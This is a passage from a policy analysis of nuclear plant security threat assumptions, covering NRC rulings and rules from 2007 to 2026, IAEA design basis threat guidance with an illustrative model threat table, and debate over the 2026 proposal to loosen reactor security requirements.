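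The ruling does not show that plants could survive an airliner. The court could overturn the NRC's decision only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and Hall allowed that the NRC's conclusion about other agencies could be "right or wrong". She also noted that the NRC no longer had the broad discretion that the *Siegel* court had given the AEC in 1968, because the NRC had since made the DBT part of adequate protection and Congress had told it what to consider.

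Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could use the "reasonable" standard and withhold protected information, but dissented on aircraft. He listed studies in the court record that contradicted the NRC's conclusion. In a 1982 study, Argonne National Laboratory warned that a crash might cause "serious damage if not total meltdown" of a reactor core. The NRC's own 2001 study found a substantial chance of catastrophic damage to pools of used fuel. The NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned these studies. It also had not offered to let the judges read its secret studies privately, even with parts blacked out, so they had to accept the NRC's account of those studies "on faith".

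Thomas also asked why barriers were essential against truck bombs but not worth considering against aircraft. Hall answered that the 1994 barriers had been an extra precaution, so they did not show what adequate protection required. His answer is legally sound, but it doesn't explain why a similar precaution against aircraft would not be worth its cost.

Thomas's older studies are weaker evidence than they first appear, because most came before the 2002 order and the Argonne study found that a meltdown would require several failures at once. The NRC may well have had better analysis of plants as they stood in 2007. But it did not explain why the older studies no longer applied, which it could have done without revealing how to attack a plant.

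### The 2009 rule for new reactors

By the time of the ruling, the NRC had dealt with aircraft separately for plants not yet built. Its *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), published on 12 June, required applicants to assess how their design would respond to the impact of a large commercial aircraft. They had to find design features that would keep the reactor core cool or the containment building intact with less reliance on operators. They also had to address the cooling of used fuel and the condition of its pool.

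The NRC did not add aircraft to the DBT. It still treated an airliner attack as beyond what a plant had to withstand for adequate protection, and in a February 2009 press release it cited the 2002 order as the protection for existing plants. Asking more of new designs made sense because it is far easier to move a pump or thicken a wall on a drawing than in a working reactor. This approach also meant that older plants, which were not designed for such an impact, had to meet the weaker requirement.

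Because the 2009 rule was an extra precaution, the NRC could later remove it more easily. The NRC published *The Sunset Rule* (2026) in April 2026, after a presidential order to put expiry dates on regulations. It explained that it did not have to show that plants would remain adequately protected without the 2009 rule, because adequate protection had never depended on it. The 2009 rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it after asking for comments on its costs and benefits. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, who said that with so many companies now designing reactors, "The enhancement doesn't outweigh the cost."

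The rule's benefits were always hard to measure, and in 2009 the NRC quantified only its costs. The main benefit was better knowledge of how a new reactor would cope. The NRC's 2026 case relies partly on later rules that require plants to plan for large fires and explosions. Commenters objected that those rules concern the response to damage, while the 2009 rule made designers reduce the damage in advance, and the NRC agreed that the objectives were "slightly different". It also argued that stronger airport security and hardened cockpits had made an attack less likely since 2009. The cockpit argument is weak, because the NRC had already listed reinforced cockpit doors among the improvements in 2007, two years before it adopted the rule.

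### What secrecy protected and what it cost

Keeping the numbers secret clearly helps defenders, because a group that knew how many attackers and what size of bomb a plant had prepared for could bring more people or build a larger bomb. Without the numbers, attackers have to guess, and they may overestimate the defence and give up.

This argument is much stronger for withholding quantities than for withholding reasons. The NRC could have published criteria for including a weapon, as Jaczko and GAO wanted, without naming any weapon. It objected that criteria would restrict its judgement, but that is an argument for flexibility rather than secrecy.

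The NRC had also used security as a reason to keep terrorism out of environmental reviews, which involve the public. Mondaq's legal summary *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that, in a case about a storage site for used fuel, the NRC argued that such a review was the wrong place for sensitive security issues. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC in 2006. In 2007 the NRC used a similar argument when it declined to prepare a full environmental study for the DBT rule. The 2009 court did not require the study, but for different reasons.

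Several substitutes partly made up for the lack of public scrutiny:

- GAO's auditors could see protected information, so they could trace the changes that followed NEI's comments, which no public commenter could have done.
- The Energy Policy Act required two reports to Congress each year on force-on-force exercises, one classified and one public. The NRC also began to disclose whether inspectors had found problems in a particular site's exercise, but not what the problems were.
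- Congressional committees could question the NRC, the industry and its critics, and could change the law. Congress used that power in 2005, but it left the choice of numbers to the NRC.

GAO was the most effective of these because it could compare the secret decisions with the evidence for them. But it could only recommend changes, and its public report could not reveal the numbers. Readers therefore had to trust GAO's judgement instead of the NRC's, which was still an improvement because GAO had no stake in the answer.

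NEI, which had a financial reason to want the numbers lower, had clearance to read them, while the groups that wanted them higher did not. Two states also had clearance, but they were there to represent their own residents. If the DBT was too demanding, the NRC would quickly hear complaints from people who could cite the exact figure, but it had to rely on its own staff, other agencies or an occasional audit to notice if the DBT was too weak. The NRC could have reduced this imbalance without publishing anything by clearing a few independent experts to argue for a stronger DBT.

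## 2009 to 2021: the international guidance on setting and revising a threat statement

While the NRC and its critics argued over the US DBT, the IAEA was writing a procedure that any government could follow. The agency first published recommendations on protecting nuclear material in 1972 and has issued them as INFCIRC/225 since 1975. The recommendations first included the DBT in their fourth revision, in 1999, according to *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010). That was 22 years after the NRC issued its first DBT. In 2001 the IAEA's board adopted twelve principles of physical protection, and in 2005 the parties to the main treaty on the subject agreed to add the principles to it. One principle is that a state should base its protection on its "current evaluation of the threat".

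The IAEA sets out the step-by-step method in a separate guide, first published in 2009 as *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat*. In May 2021, the IAEA replaced that version with number 10-G (Rev. 1) in its Nuclear Security Series.

| Subject | 2009 guide | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| From threat assessment to DBT | Three phases | Five tasks |
| Cyberattack | One skill in a list of attributes | Remote, insider and combined attacks, with a separate part of the model DBT |
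| Simpler alternative | An "alternative threat statement", in outline | The representative threat statement, with four tasks of its own |
| Regular review | Interval left to the state | Every 12 to 18 months, as an example |
| Model DBT | None | A table to fill in |

In 2009 the IAEA treated hacking as another skill attackers might have, like engineering. In 2021 it asked states to consider attacks on the computers that run a plant's safety systems, alarms, nuclear material accounting and emergency communications. Attackers might tamper with software before a supplier delivers it, or forge electronic passes for an armed raid. The IAEA considers it very unlikely that a cyberattack alone could remove nuclear material from a building, but such an attack could disable the measures that would stop a thief.

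The representative threat statement is for less dangerous material, such as some of the radiation sources that hospitals use. It describes attackers in less detail than a DBT and is not specific to one site. The regulator typically turns it into fixed rules, for example about locks and alarms, without telling the hospital which attackers it had in mind. An operator with a DBT designs its own defence, so a revision of the DBT can make that defence inadequate at once. A hospital still complies until the regulator rewrites the rules, even if attackers can already get past its locks.

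The IAEA recommends that states consider a DBT, the more demanding method, wherever theft or sabotage would have severe consequences. For less dangerous material, they should still consider one if someone is known to be planning an attack, if a capable group's intentions are unclear, or if the information is too poor to judge.

### The five tasks

Intelligence agencies, police, the military and the nuclear regulator first produce a threat assessment. The IAEA wants it to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, whereas the questions NRC staff used from 1999 relied heavily on past use of a capability.

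Suppose a country has a research reactor with a pool of used fuel. Its threat assessment describes militants who have raided police stations, a gang of arms smugglers, protesters who break into military bases and damage equipment, and thieves who steal copper cable. The responsible authority then has five tasks:

1. Screen the assessed threats. The authority identifies what attackers could steal or damage with unacceptable results, here the fuel and the pumps that cool the pool. The copper thieves could not lift fuel out of the pool and have no reason to wreck the pumps, so it drops them. The smugglers have shown no interest in nuclear material, but they are capable, work for money and are poorly understood, so it keeps them. It also keeps the militants and the protesters.
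2. Collate the attributes. The authority groups the militants and smugglers into one armed type of attacker and makes the protesters an unarmed type.
3. Adjust for policy. Information about the militants is thin, so the authority raises the number of armed attackers from five to six. The militants have also captured an anti-tank weapon. The authority decides that the reactor's guards can't be expected to defend against it and leaves it to the army.
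4. Tailor the result to the site. The reactor is far from any river or coast, so the authority leaves out boats.
5. Finalise the DBT. Other agencies and the operator comment, but one authority makes the final decision and is responsible for it.

The first three tasks correspond to the three phases in the 2009 guidance. Tailoring lets a state set a different DBT for each facility, whereas the NRC's commissioners had rejected a proposal to assume a smaller vehicle bomb at sites with little land.

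### Three rules against self-deception

An authority must not exclude attackers from the DBT because existing defences would stop them. The IAEA explains that an operator might later remove those defences if nothing in the DBT required them. For example, if a regulator left out vehicle bombs because every plant already had barriers, a plant could take its barriers down and still comply. The fourth task could lead to the same mistake, because the authority may then consider the facility's design, which includes defences such as thick walls.

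The second rule is that a DBT should describe attackers who could exist, rather than combine the worst traits of every group. Suppose the smugglers have fifteen members and plenty of money, and the five militants have explosives and are willing to kill. Adding these traits together produces fifteen well-funded attackers who have explosives and are willing to kill. No such group exists, but the operator would have to pay to defend against it. This rule mainly prevents exaggeration. An authority could also misuse it to dismiss the possibility of an alliance between two groups, though the IAEA does want planners to consider whether different attackers might cooperate.

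Under the third rule, the authority records why it excluded each adversary and reconsiders the decision if new information affects the reason. A recorded reason helped with the vehicle bomb, because the World Trade Center bombing plainly undermined what the NRC had written in 1991. However, the commissioners' 2003 memorandum gave no reason for removing two weapons, so a later official could not tell from it whether new intelligence or a cheaper defence was grounds for restoring them.

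The 2021 rule would not clearly have covered those weapons. It applies to adversaries that the authority screens out in the first task, and the IAEA gives no equivalent instruction for weapons that the authority removes in the third. The 2009 guide was broader, because the IAEA told the authority to document its assumptions and decisions in developing the DBT. Some national advice also goes further. The British Nuclear Institute's *Vulnerability Assessments* recommends that a site have evidence for any threat it discounts.

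### Where the operator's duty ends

The captured anti-tank weapon is above a threshold that the IAEA expects each state to set. The operator is mainly responsible for protecting against attackers below the threshold, and the state for protecting against those above it, because an operator may lack the means to stop a stronger attack. The operator may still have to help, for instance by limiting the damage. The IAEA bases its threshold on what attackers can do, while the "enemy of the United States" rule also depends on who they are.

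In 2009 the IAEA also set an upper limit above the DBT. The state had the main responsibility for threats between the DBT and this limit, and nobody would set aside resources for threats beyond it, although existing defences might still help. The 2021 guide has no such limit, and the IAEA expects the state to plan for the threats that it leaves out of the DBT. On paper, this closes the gap that POGO complained about in the American system. But no state can prepare for every conceivable attack, and under the older guide officials at least had to decide which ones they would not prepare for.

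### Cost as an open factor

The IAEA accepts cost as a reason to assume a weaker attacker. In the third task, the authority may weigh the facility's benefit to society against the harm from a successful attack and the cost of preventing it. It may also compare that cost with what the country spends to protect other dangerous targets, such as chemicals. Other policy factors are likely to make the assumed attackers stronger, including the wish for some margin when the evidence is poor and concern for the confidence of the public and neighbouring countries.

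GAO had criticised the NRC for mixing industry comments into its analysis of the threat. The IAEA's sequence is better, because the authority describes the attackers before it adjusts that description for cost. If the authority records each stage, an auditor can see how much the adjustment changed the description. But the IAEA also invites operators to suggest threats for the DBT and to comment on the financial effects, and it doesn't require the separate office that GAO recommended for handling such comments.

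In its 2009 guide, the IAEA warned that worries about cost should not lead to an "understatement of the threat", but it left this warning out of the 2021 version. Neither version gives weights for the policy factors, so two authorities could follow the procedure faithfully and reach very different results.

### A completed DBT and one revision

The 2021 guide ends with a blank model DBT. The table below fills it in for the invented reactor.

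| Attribute | Armed attackers | Unarmed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes |
| Number | 6 | 12 |
| Funding | High | Low |
| Inside help | Active, non-violent | Passive, non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth, then force | Stealth |
| Planning | Know the layout; can stage a diversion | Know the layout |
| Willing to kill | Yes | No |
| Willing to die | No | No |
| Route | Road | Road |
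| Weapons | Automatic weapons, side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosives | 5 kg, commercial | Not applicable |
| Tools | Power tools | Hand tools |
| Technical skills | Breaching doors, cutting communications | Cutting communications |
| Insider in a physical attack | Worker who handles the fuel | Employee with a pass |
| Software | Malware | Standard tools |
| Cyber expertise | Tricking staff, attacking office computers | Tricking staff |
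| Hardware | Computers, phones | Computers, phones |
| Can tamper with supplies | No | No |
| Persistence | Long term | Repeated attempts |
| Insider in a cyberattack | Ordinary user of the control system | None |

A year later, intelligence officers learn that the militants have started training for suicide attacks. The authority changes the armed attackers' willingness to die from "no" to "yes". It checks that the other entries are still credible and leaves them unchanged.

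The change affects how much protection the fuel's own radiation provides. INFCIRC/225 sorts nuclear material into three categories, with the strictest protection for Category I. The reactor's fuel contained more than 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when it was new, which put it in Category I. States have long been able to lower used fuel by one category if it gives off more than 100 rads an hour at one metre, on the theory that the radiation would keep thieves away. At 100 rads an hour, a thief who worked one metre from the fuel for twenty minutes would absorb about 33 rads, which would raise the risk of cancer but would not stop the theft.

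In the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, published in 2011, the IAEA therefore advised states to think carefully before lowering the category if their assumed attackers are willing to die. Everton and colleagues thought this small change could affect security systems more than any other in the revision. If the invented state moves the fuel back from Category II to Category I, the operator may need stronger barriers and more guards. It may also have to hold force-on-force exercises, which the revision gives as an example of how to test protection for Category I material.

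The guards' task also becomes harder. Attackers who are willing to die are less likely to run away when guards open fire, and they don't need an escape route. A plan to let thieves leave and then trap them on the only road would not work against attackers who meant to blow up the fuel beside the pool.

The invented operator now has to write new attack scenarios and a new security plan. The IAEA expects the state to check existing protection against a revised DBT, but neither guide sets a deadline for improvements or explains whether the reactor may keep running until they are made. The NRC had answered both questions in 2003 with a deadline and interim measures. The operator might find it cheaper to send the fuel away, and the authority could then reconsider the risk of theft.

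### Keeping the DBT current

The IAEA suggests a regular review of the threat assessment and the DBT, for example every 12 to 18 months. The review follows the same steps as the original work and may end without any change. Four kinds of event could prompt an earlier one:

- an attack or other event anywhere, nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat or how officials see it
- a change in policy, law or international arrangements that affects who is responsible for what
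- a change at nuclear facilities that alters the possible consequences, such as a new type of facility or the removal of highly enriched uranium
- a proposal from a government authority, a technical support organisation or an operator

The last item in the 2009 list covered any "interested party", which would have included a campaign group like the Committee to Bridge the Gap. The 2021 list gives only examples, so a state could still accept a request from the public.

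Reviews and triggers alone are not enough. The Middle Eastern vehicle bombings of the 1980s would have met the first condition, but the NRC considered them and left its DBT unchanged. The first condition also works best for attacks that have already happened. If a dangerous tool becomes cheap but nobody has yet used it in an attack, officials may not notice until the regular review, in which the IAEA suggests they consider new capabilities with no known link to nuclear security.

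Some threats develop faster than a government can review its DBT. The IAEA recommends that governments have a way to share urgent information with operators, and suggests that they define higher threat levels in advance, each with its own list of extra security measures. At the invented reactor, the operator might double the patrols and stop deliveries at the first level, then bring in armed police and shut the reactor down at the second. The government could raise the level on the day it learned of the suicide training and revise the DBT later.

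Preset lists of measures might have kept American plants from responding inconsistently to the NRC's advisories after September 11. But someone has to choose the measures before knowing what the new threat will be, and guards can't work double patrols indefinitely.

For new facilities, the IAEA advises states to consider designing against stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because later upgrades can be expensive. The hypothetical plant whose guards needed 6 minutes to respond failed when a new tool cut its delay from 8 minutes to 4. If its owner had designed it for 13 minutes of delay, the same tool would have left 6.5 minutes, and the plant would still have passed. The extra barriers are wasted if the threat never grows, or if it grows in a way that barriers don't affect, such as a cyberattack.

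### How states use the guidance

The guide is not binding on any state. INFCIRC/225 isn't binding in itself either, but some countries make it binding through trade agreements. Everton and colleagues, who worked for Australia's nuclear safeguards office, report that all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require the other country to apply INFCIRC/225. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, reports that national regulators elsewhere often say they follow its "spirit" but not every word.

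The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets a national DBT. Each licensee also assesses the local threats to its own site and has to account for any credible ones in its design, according to a CNSC question-and-answer document. The site assessments are secret.

Canada has also been slow to update its rules. The government proposed new ones in *Nuclear Security Regulations, 2023* (Canada Gazette, 2022) because threats and technology had "evolved dramatically" and the old rules needed to match international guidance. It published the final *Nuclear Security Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) three years later. Licensees must now review their security plans every year but need to repeat the site assessment only every five years (Justice Laws Website). The Canadian Nuclear Association's *Safety and Security* lists yearly assessments among the main requirements, so the new minimum appears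 to be looser. The five-year interval applies only to local threats, and the Commission can revise the national DBT separately.

Outsiders can learn how often a Canadian site must look for new threats, but not what it finds or how strong the national DBT is. The same is true in most countries. The IAEA sends teams of foreign experts to review a country's nuclear security if its government asks. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues found in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)* that only a third of countries with nuclear materials or facilities had requested such a visit in the previous five years. Only Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Sweden had published any results from recent visits.

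Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a state has followed the procedure well, and the procedure sets no minimum threat. The model table has a space for the number of attackers, and a state could enter two or twenty. Bunn and colleagues want every country to protect its power plants and its most dangerous material against at least three threats: a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders who can split into teams, and the two working together. Their argument is strongest for theft, because terrorists could steal material in a country with a weak DBT and use it in another.

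A common minimum would be difficult to agree on because all the IAEA's members would have to accept it, and states regard nuclear security as their own responsibility. The members decided in 2024 to revise INFCIRC/225 again, and experts began meeting early in 2025. Lackner favours limited changes, partly because countries can adopt them faster, and thinks the new text should avoid naming particular emerging threats because it has to last at least ten years. The plan for the revision, which Lackner calls relatively modest, covers clearer definitions, computer security, insiders and new technologies.

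## 2010 to 2026: new kinds of attack and the drive to cut security costs

The NRC named cyberattacks in the DBT in 2007, five years after it first ordered licensees to consider them, and plants took another decade to build the defences. In March 2009 it adopted requirements for protecting the computers and networks that support a plant's safety, security and emergency planning. Licensees submitted their plans that November. By the end of 2012 they had taken the most urgent steps, such as isolating important control systems from outside networks, and most finished the rest around the end of 2017. By comparison, the vehicle barriers of the 1990s and the new security plans of 2004 had each taken about three years. A plant can contain thousands of digital devices, and engineers had to work out which of them an attacker could use to cause harm.

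In the security rule it proposed in June 2026, the NRC (2026) reports that all operating plants have now fully implemented their cybersecurity plans. It wants to cut about 19 percent of the controls in its guidance because they concern general computer hygiene more than safety or security. Some of these controls may well be unnecessary, but cybersecurity is the area where inspectors most often find plants falling short.

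The NRC also wants to relax the protection of safeguards information, which includes the DBT's secret numbers. Licensees may now store it only on stand-alone computers. Under the proposal they could view it over a network, with encryption and other controls that meet federal standards. The NRC considers the present restrictions excessive partly because the DBT focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors". That reason is weak, because a foreign intelligence service could steal a plant's security plan and pass it to terrorists. The NRC's other reasons are better. Computer security has matured since the NRC wrote the restrictions, and engineers can't easily design security into a new reactor when they have to work on isolated computers.

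### Drones and the war in Ukraine

In September 2019, unidentified drones flew over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on two successive nights. The NRC decided that year not to require plants to defend against drones. Its staff had concluded that attackers could not use commercially available drones to exploit any significant weakness at a power plant. Attackers could use a drone to film the site, but the DBT already assumes that they know the site well. Federal law at the time also did not allow private companies to shoot drones down.

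The staff had reasoned in a similar way about boat bombs, starting from what a plant could withstand. The conclusion holds only while drones can't carry much, so the NRC needs to recheck it whenever they improve. Its 2026 proposal makes one small change on drones. Licensees would report suspicious activity involving "crewed/uncrewed aviation-related assets" instead of "aircraft", which makes it clear that drones are included, but licensees still would not have to stop them.

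When Russia invaded Ukraine, its troops became the first to seize working nuclear power reactors. They took the closed Chernobyl plant on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March, after a fight in which a training building caught fire. In April 2024 drones struck the Zaporizhzhia site, and one hit the dome of a reactor building. In February 2025 a drone with an explosive warhead tore a hole in the steel arch over Chernobyl's wrecked reactor.

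No private guard force could have stopped an army with armoured vehicles, and the "enemy of the United States" rule would not require an American licensee to try. To that extent, the war supports the AEC's reasoning of 1967. But the Zaporizhzhia plant's staff still had to keep six reactors cool under occupation, while the fighting repeatedly cut the power lines to the site and left it dependent on diesel generators. Even when a government is responsible for fighting off an attack, cooling the fuel remains the plant staff's job. Both the IAEA's guidance and the NRC's 2002 order on large fires and explosions allow for this.

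Drones are harder to classify as either a military or a terrorist weapon. Both armies in Ukraine fly cheap commercial models fitted with explosives, and the Islamic State was doing the same in Iraq by 2017. The NRC's screening process after September 11 began by setting aside capabilities typical of a foreign military. An analyst who looked only at the strikes on Ukrainian plants could exclude armed drones at that step, before considering how easily a terrorist could buy one.

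### From "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance"

The NRC's security rules require "high assurance" that a plant is protected, while its safety rules require "reasonable assurance". On 5 October 2016, in a decision about the force-on-force programme, the commissioners held that the two standards were functionally equivalent. They added that the NRC should not apply its security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The NRC's 2026 proposal would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in six provisions, including the main security rule for reactors and the cybersecurity rule.

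Neither phrase is defined by a number, so nobody can calculate how far the standard moved in 2016, or whether it moved at all. The commissioners had legal support, because courts had long accepted that adequate protection does not have to be absolute. The decision still weakens the position of an inspector who wants more from a plant, because the stronger word no longer means more than the weaker one.

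### The order to cut burdens

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC eighteen months to revise its regulations wholesale. Section 5(g) directs the agency to change its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

The second half of that instruction could justify either stricter or looser rules, but most of what followed was looser. In February 2026 the NRC dropped three planned rules that would have strengthened security for used fuel and for an underground repository. It had proposed one of them in December 2007. According to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), one reason the agency gave was the order's effect on its priorities. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by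 Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the NRC also abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had formed after September 11.

On 3 April 2026 the NRC commissioners voted for security inspections that use about half the resources of the old ones. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) explains that inspectors will assess a plant's security as a whole instead of checking separate requirements one by one. Inspectors based at the plant will still watch daily operations, and regional specialists will look closely at a sample of topics such as access control, equipment maintenance and training. Licensees will write more of the scenarios for the mock attacks, and the NRC will still review and approve those scenarios.

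Some of the problems that inspectors found after 2001 were details, such as a vehicle barrier that stood too close to two structures. An inspector with half the time is less likely to notice such details, although a long checklist can also distract inspectors from whether the guards would defeat an attack. The licensee also has an interest in scenarios that its guards can handle, so the NRC's review of those scenarios matters more than it did before.

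### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The NRC announced its proposed security rule on 23 June 2026, published it three days later and took comments until 27 July. It published at least four other proposed rules during that month. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) remarks that new rules and proposals were coming so fast that they were hard to track.

For power reactors, the main changes are these:

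| Subject | Rule in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What security must prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of used fuel | A release that exceeds set radiation doses |
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the licensee's strategy needs |
| Reliance on police or other outside forces | They support the plant's own responders | They may provide some or all of the armed response |
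| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Every year | Every three years |
| On-the-job training for guards | 40 hours | The licensee decides |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |

The drills and exercises in the table are those a licensee runs for its own guards, separately from the NRC's inspection every three years. A plant would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year, but each guard would need to take part in only one out of three.

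Plants that comply with the present rule would also comply with the new one without changes. The looser methods are mostly optional, and the NRC expects them to suit mainly new reactor designs that have security built in and don't use ordinary water as a coolant. A licensee that wanted to rely entirely on police would need the commissioners' approval first.

A company that has closed a reactor and moved all its used fuel into dry casks could choose a set of rules that doesn't require it to defend against the DBT. This is reasonable, since no reactor is left to sabotage and the heavy casks limit what attackers could release. Companies in this position already ask the NRC for exemptions one by one.

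The NRC's proposal would tighten one area, the rules for moderate quantities of weapons-usable material, known as Category II, which date from 1979. Studies after September 11 found weaknesses that those rules did not address, and the NRC ordered extra measures for factories with larger and smaller quantities. Only research reactors held Category II material at the time, so the NRC accepted written commitments from them instead. Companies now want to fuel new power reactors with high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. Under the proposal, a Category II site would have to detect intruders promptly, delay a bulk theft and keep the material in a controlled area. The UCS calls this the rule's one bright spot. The NRC has known about these weaknesses for most of the time since 2001, which shows how slowly a finding about the threat can change the rules.

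The NRC estimates that the proposal would save $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. Nearly all the savings would go to the industry, about $45 million to $52 million a year, and some would come from changes unrelated to guards, such as simpler drug testing. Plants spent more than the higher estimate on security in the three years after September 11.

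These savings are too small to reflect mass layoffs of guards. According to Commissioner McGaffigan's 2007 figures, a site employed about five officers for each one on duty, so keeping ten responders on shift would require about 50 employees. If each cost $100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a plant that cut those jobs would save $5 million annually, and nine such plants would account for the whole $45 million. The NRC therefore either assumed that few plants would cut that many jobs or left those savings out of its estimate.

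### How assurance can fall while the threat stays the same

Under these changes, plants would still have to defend against the DBT, but the NRC would change what counts as a successful defence and how often guards practise it. None of the changes depends on a finding that attackers have become weaker.

The new measure of success comes from the NRC's licensing rules. An applicant for a reactor licence assumes that much of the core has melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It has to show that a person at the edge of the surrounding exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours. The same limit applies further out for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The NRC uses 25 rem as a reference value for judging designs and does not mean to imply that such a dose would be acceptable for the public in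 an emergency.

Under this test, a reactor can stay within the limit even if its core melts, as long as its containment holds. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the NRC estimates that nobody outside the plant received as much as 0.1 rem. If saboteurs had caused that accident, the guards would have failed to meet the present objective but would have met the proposed one.

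The change also affects target sets. Where either of two pumps can keep a core cool, the present target set is both pumps. If a licensee adopts the new objective and shows that the containment would hold after the core melted, the target set also includes whatever attackers would have to destroy to open the containment. Attackers who destroyed only the two pumps in a mock attack would beat the guards under the present rule, making the exercise "ineffective". Under the new rule the exercise would be "marginal", because they would have destroyed only part of the target set.

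Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attackers in the DBT have a 10 percent chance of destroying both pumps and, if they do, a 30 percent chance of breaching the containment. If success means saving the core, the plant's effectiveness is 90 percent. If success means staying within the dose limit, the attackers win only 3 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.30), so effectiveness rises to 97 percent with the same plant, guards and attackers. If the NRC accepted 90 percent, the licensee could reduce its guard force until the attackers had a 33 percent chance of destroying both pumps, because 0.33 × 0.30 is still about 0.10. Redefining success can therefore allow a plant to cut its guard force even when the DBT stays the same.

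Less frequent practice may make guards worse, and even if it doesn't, it leaves the licensee with less evidence that they are good. Suppose a guard force has developed a bad habit, and each tactical drill has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. Four drills in a year would have a 59 percent chance of exposing the habit, and two drills only a 36 percent chance.

The proposal would also loosen some of the employee screening that the commissioners relied on in 2003 to make an active insider less likely. The NRC now wants to test most employees for drugs less often, stop repeating credit checks and drop the yearly review for people who see their supervisor regularly. It argues that repeated credit checks add little and that watchful colleagues notice more. Plants that join an FBI service that continuously reports new criminal activity would also need fewer repeat criminal record checks, and that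 change could well be an improvement. But if the weaker screening lets in more dangerous people, an active insider becomes more likely, and the DBT would not reflect the change.

### The case for the proposal and the case against

In the NRC's news release, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency's security rules had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026). New technology is a good reason to change the rules. Modern cameras can show more at night than a guard can see under the required lighting, so a fixed lighting level makes little sense. Citing threats is odd, though, because the natural response to a changed threat is to revise the DBT, which the NRC left unchanged.

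The NRC has a stronger case on new reactors. Some designs have no conventional core, so "core damage" means little for them, but a radiation dose can be applied to any design. The dose is also closer to what the public cares about. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, supported the proposal as a responsible way to secure new reactors without needlessly limiting nuclear power, and recommended only one change.

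A fixed minimum of ten responders also has a weakness, because it stays at ten when the DBT changes and gives no useful guidance to a plant that needs fifteen. A licensee that has to work out its own number must recalculate whenever the DBT changes. But a minimum protects the public if the licensee's calculation is wrong, and the calculations depend on judgements about detection, delay and marksmanship that are easy to get wrong.

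Lyman, in the UCS statement, argues that the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". He objects that the NRC would accept terrorist attacks with worse releases than Three Mile Island, and that local police have other priorities, fewer resources and too little training. He is right about what the dose limit would allow, since 25 rem is at least 250 times the NRC's estimate of the highest dose to anyone outside the Three Mile Island plant. He doesn't mention that relying entirely on police would need the commissioners' approval, or that the new objective would not oblige any plant to weaken its defences. How much protection would fall depends on how many owners use the options and how strictly the NRC checks their analyses.

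Police might be enough to protect a small reactor that could go without cooling for days and had barriers that would take hours to breach. At an ordinary reactor, attackers could destroy their targets long before a police tactical team arrived. A licensee relying on police would have to show that they could protect the plant against the attackers in the DBT, and a later revision that gave those attackers better tools could mean that police were no longer enough.

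The NRC justifies less frequent exercises on the grounds that plants' training programmes are mature and guards have consistently kept up their skills. Guards have a good record in NRC exercises, but they achieved it while each took part in a full exercise every year, so it doesn't establish how they would perform after three years without one. The NRC partly concedes this for new plants by asking commenters whether changes based on the existing fleet's record should apply to companies without such a record.

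The NRC's procedure also makes cuts easier than increases. Under the backfit rule, the NRC normally has to justify imposing a new burden on an existing plant. It doesn't need the same justification for an option, because a plant may decline it. In the June proposal, the NRC identified only one set of changes as a backfit, which it had to defend as necessary for adequate protection. Those changes were a clarification that could require some plants to improve security for certain nuclear material.

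Some critics doubt that the NRC is free to reject the savings it has been told to find. The Reuters report *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, which wrote that Trump's orders on nuclear power had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Its reasons included the requirement to send changes in regulation to the White House for approval. Nieh disagreed, telling Murphy that the NRC still makes and owns its decisions. He may be right about individual licences, but on security the president had told the agency to reduce burdens before its staff had analysed which ones were unnecessary.

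### Still a proposal in December 2026

The NRC had not issued a final security rule by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the comments changed it. In March, officials had said they were on target to meet the order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By 1 September, the expected date for the security rule was 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order was a licensing rule that lets applicants use test data from government reactor projects, as gHale (2026) reported in late October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*.

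If the NRC keeps to the January date and its proposed timetable, the security rule would take effect in February 2027, with a compliance date in July. Until it takes effect, each power plant still needs at least ten armed responders and must put every guard through a full exercise each year. In April, the commissioners approved the cut in inspections, which did not require a new rule.

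## 2024 to 2026: the adversaries that AI developers assume

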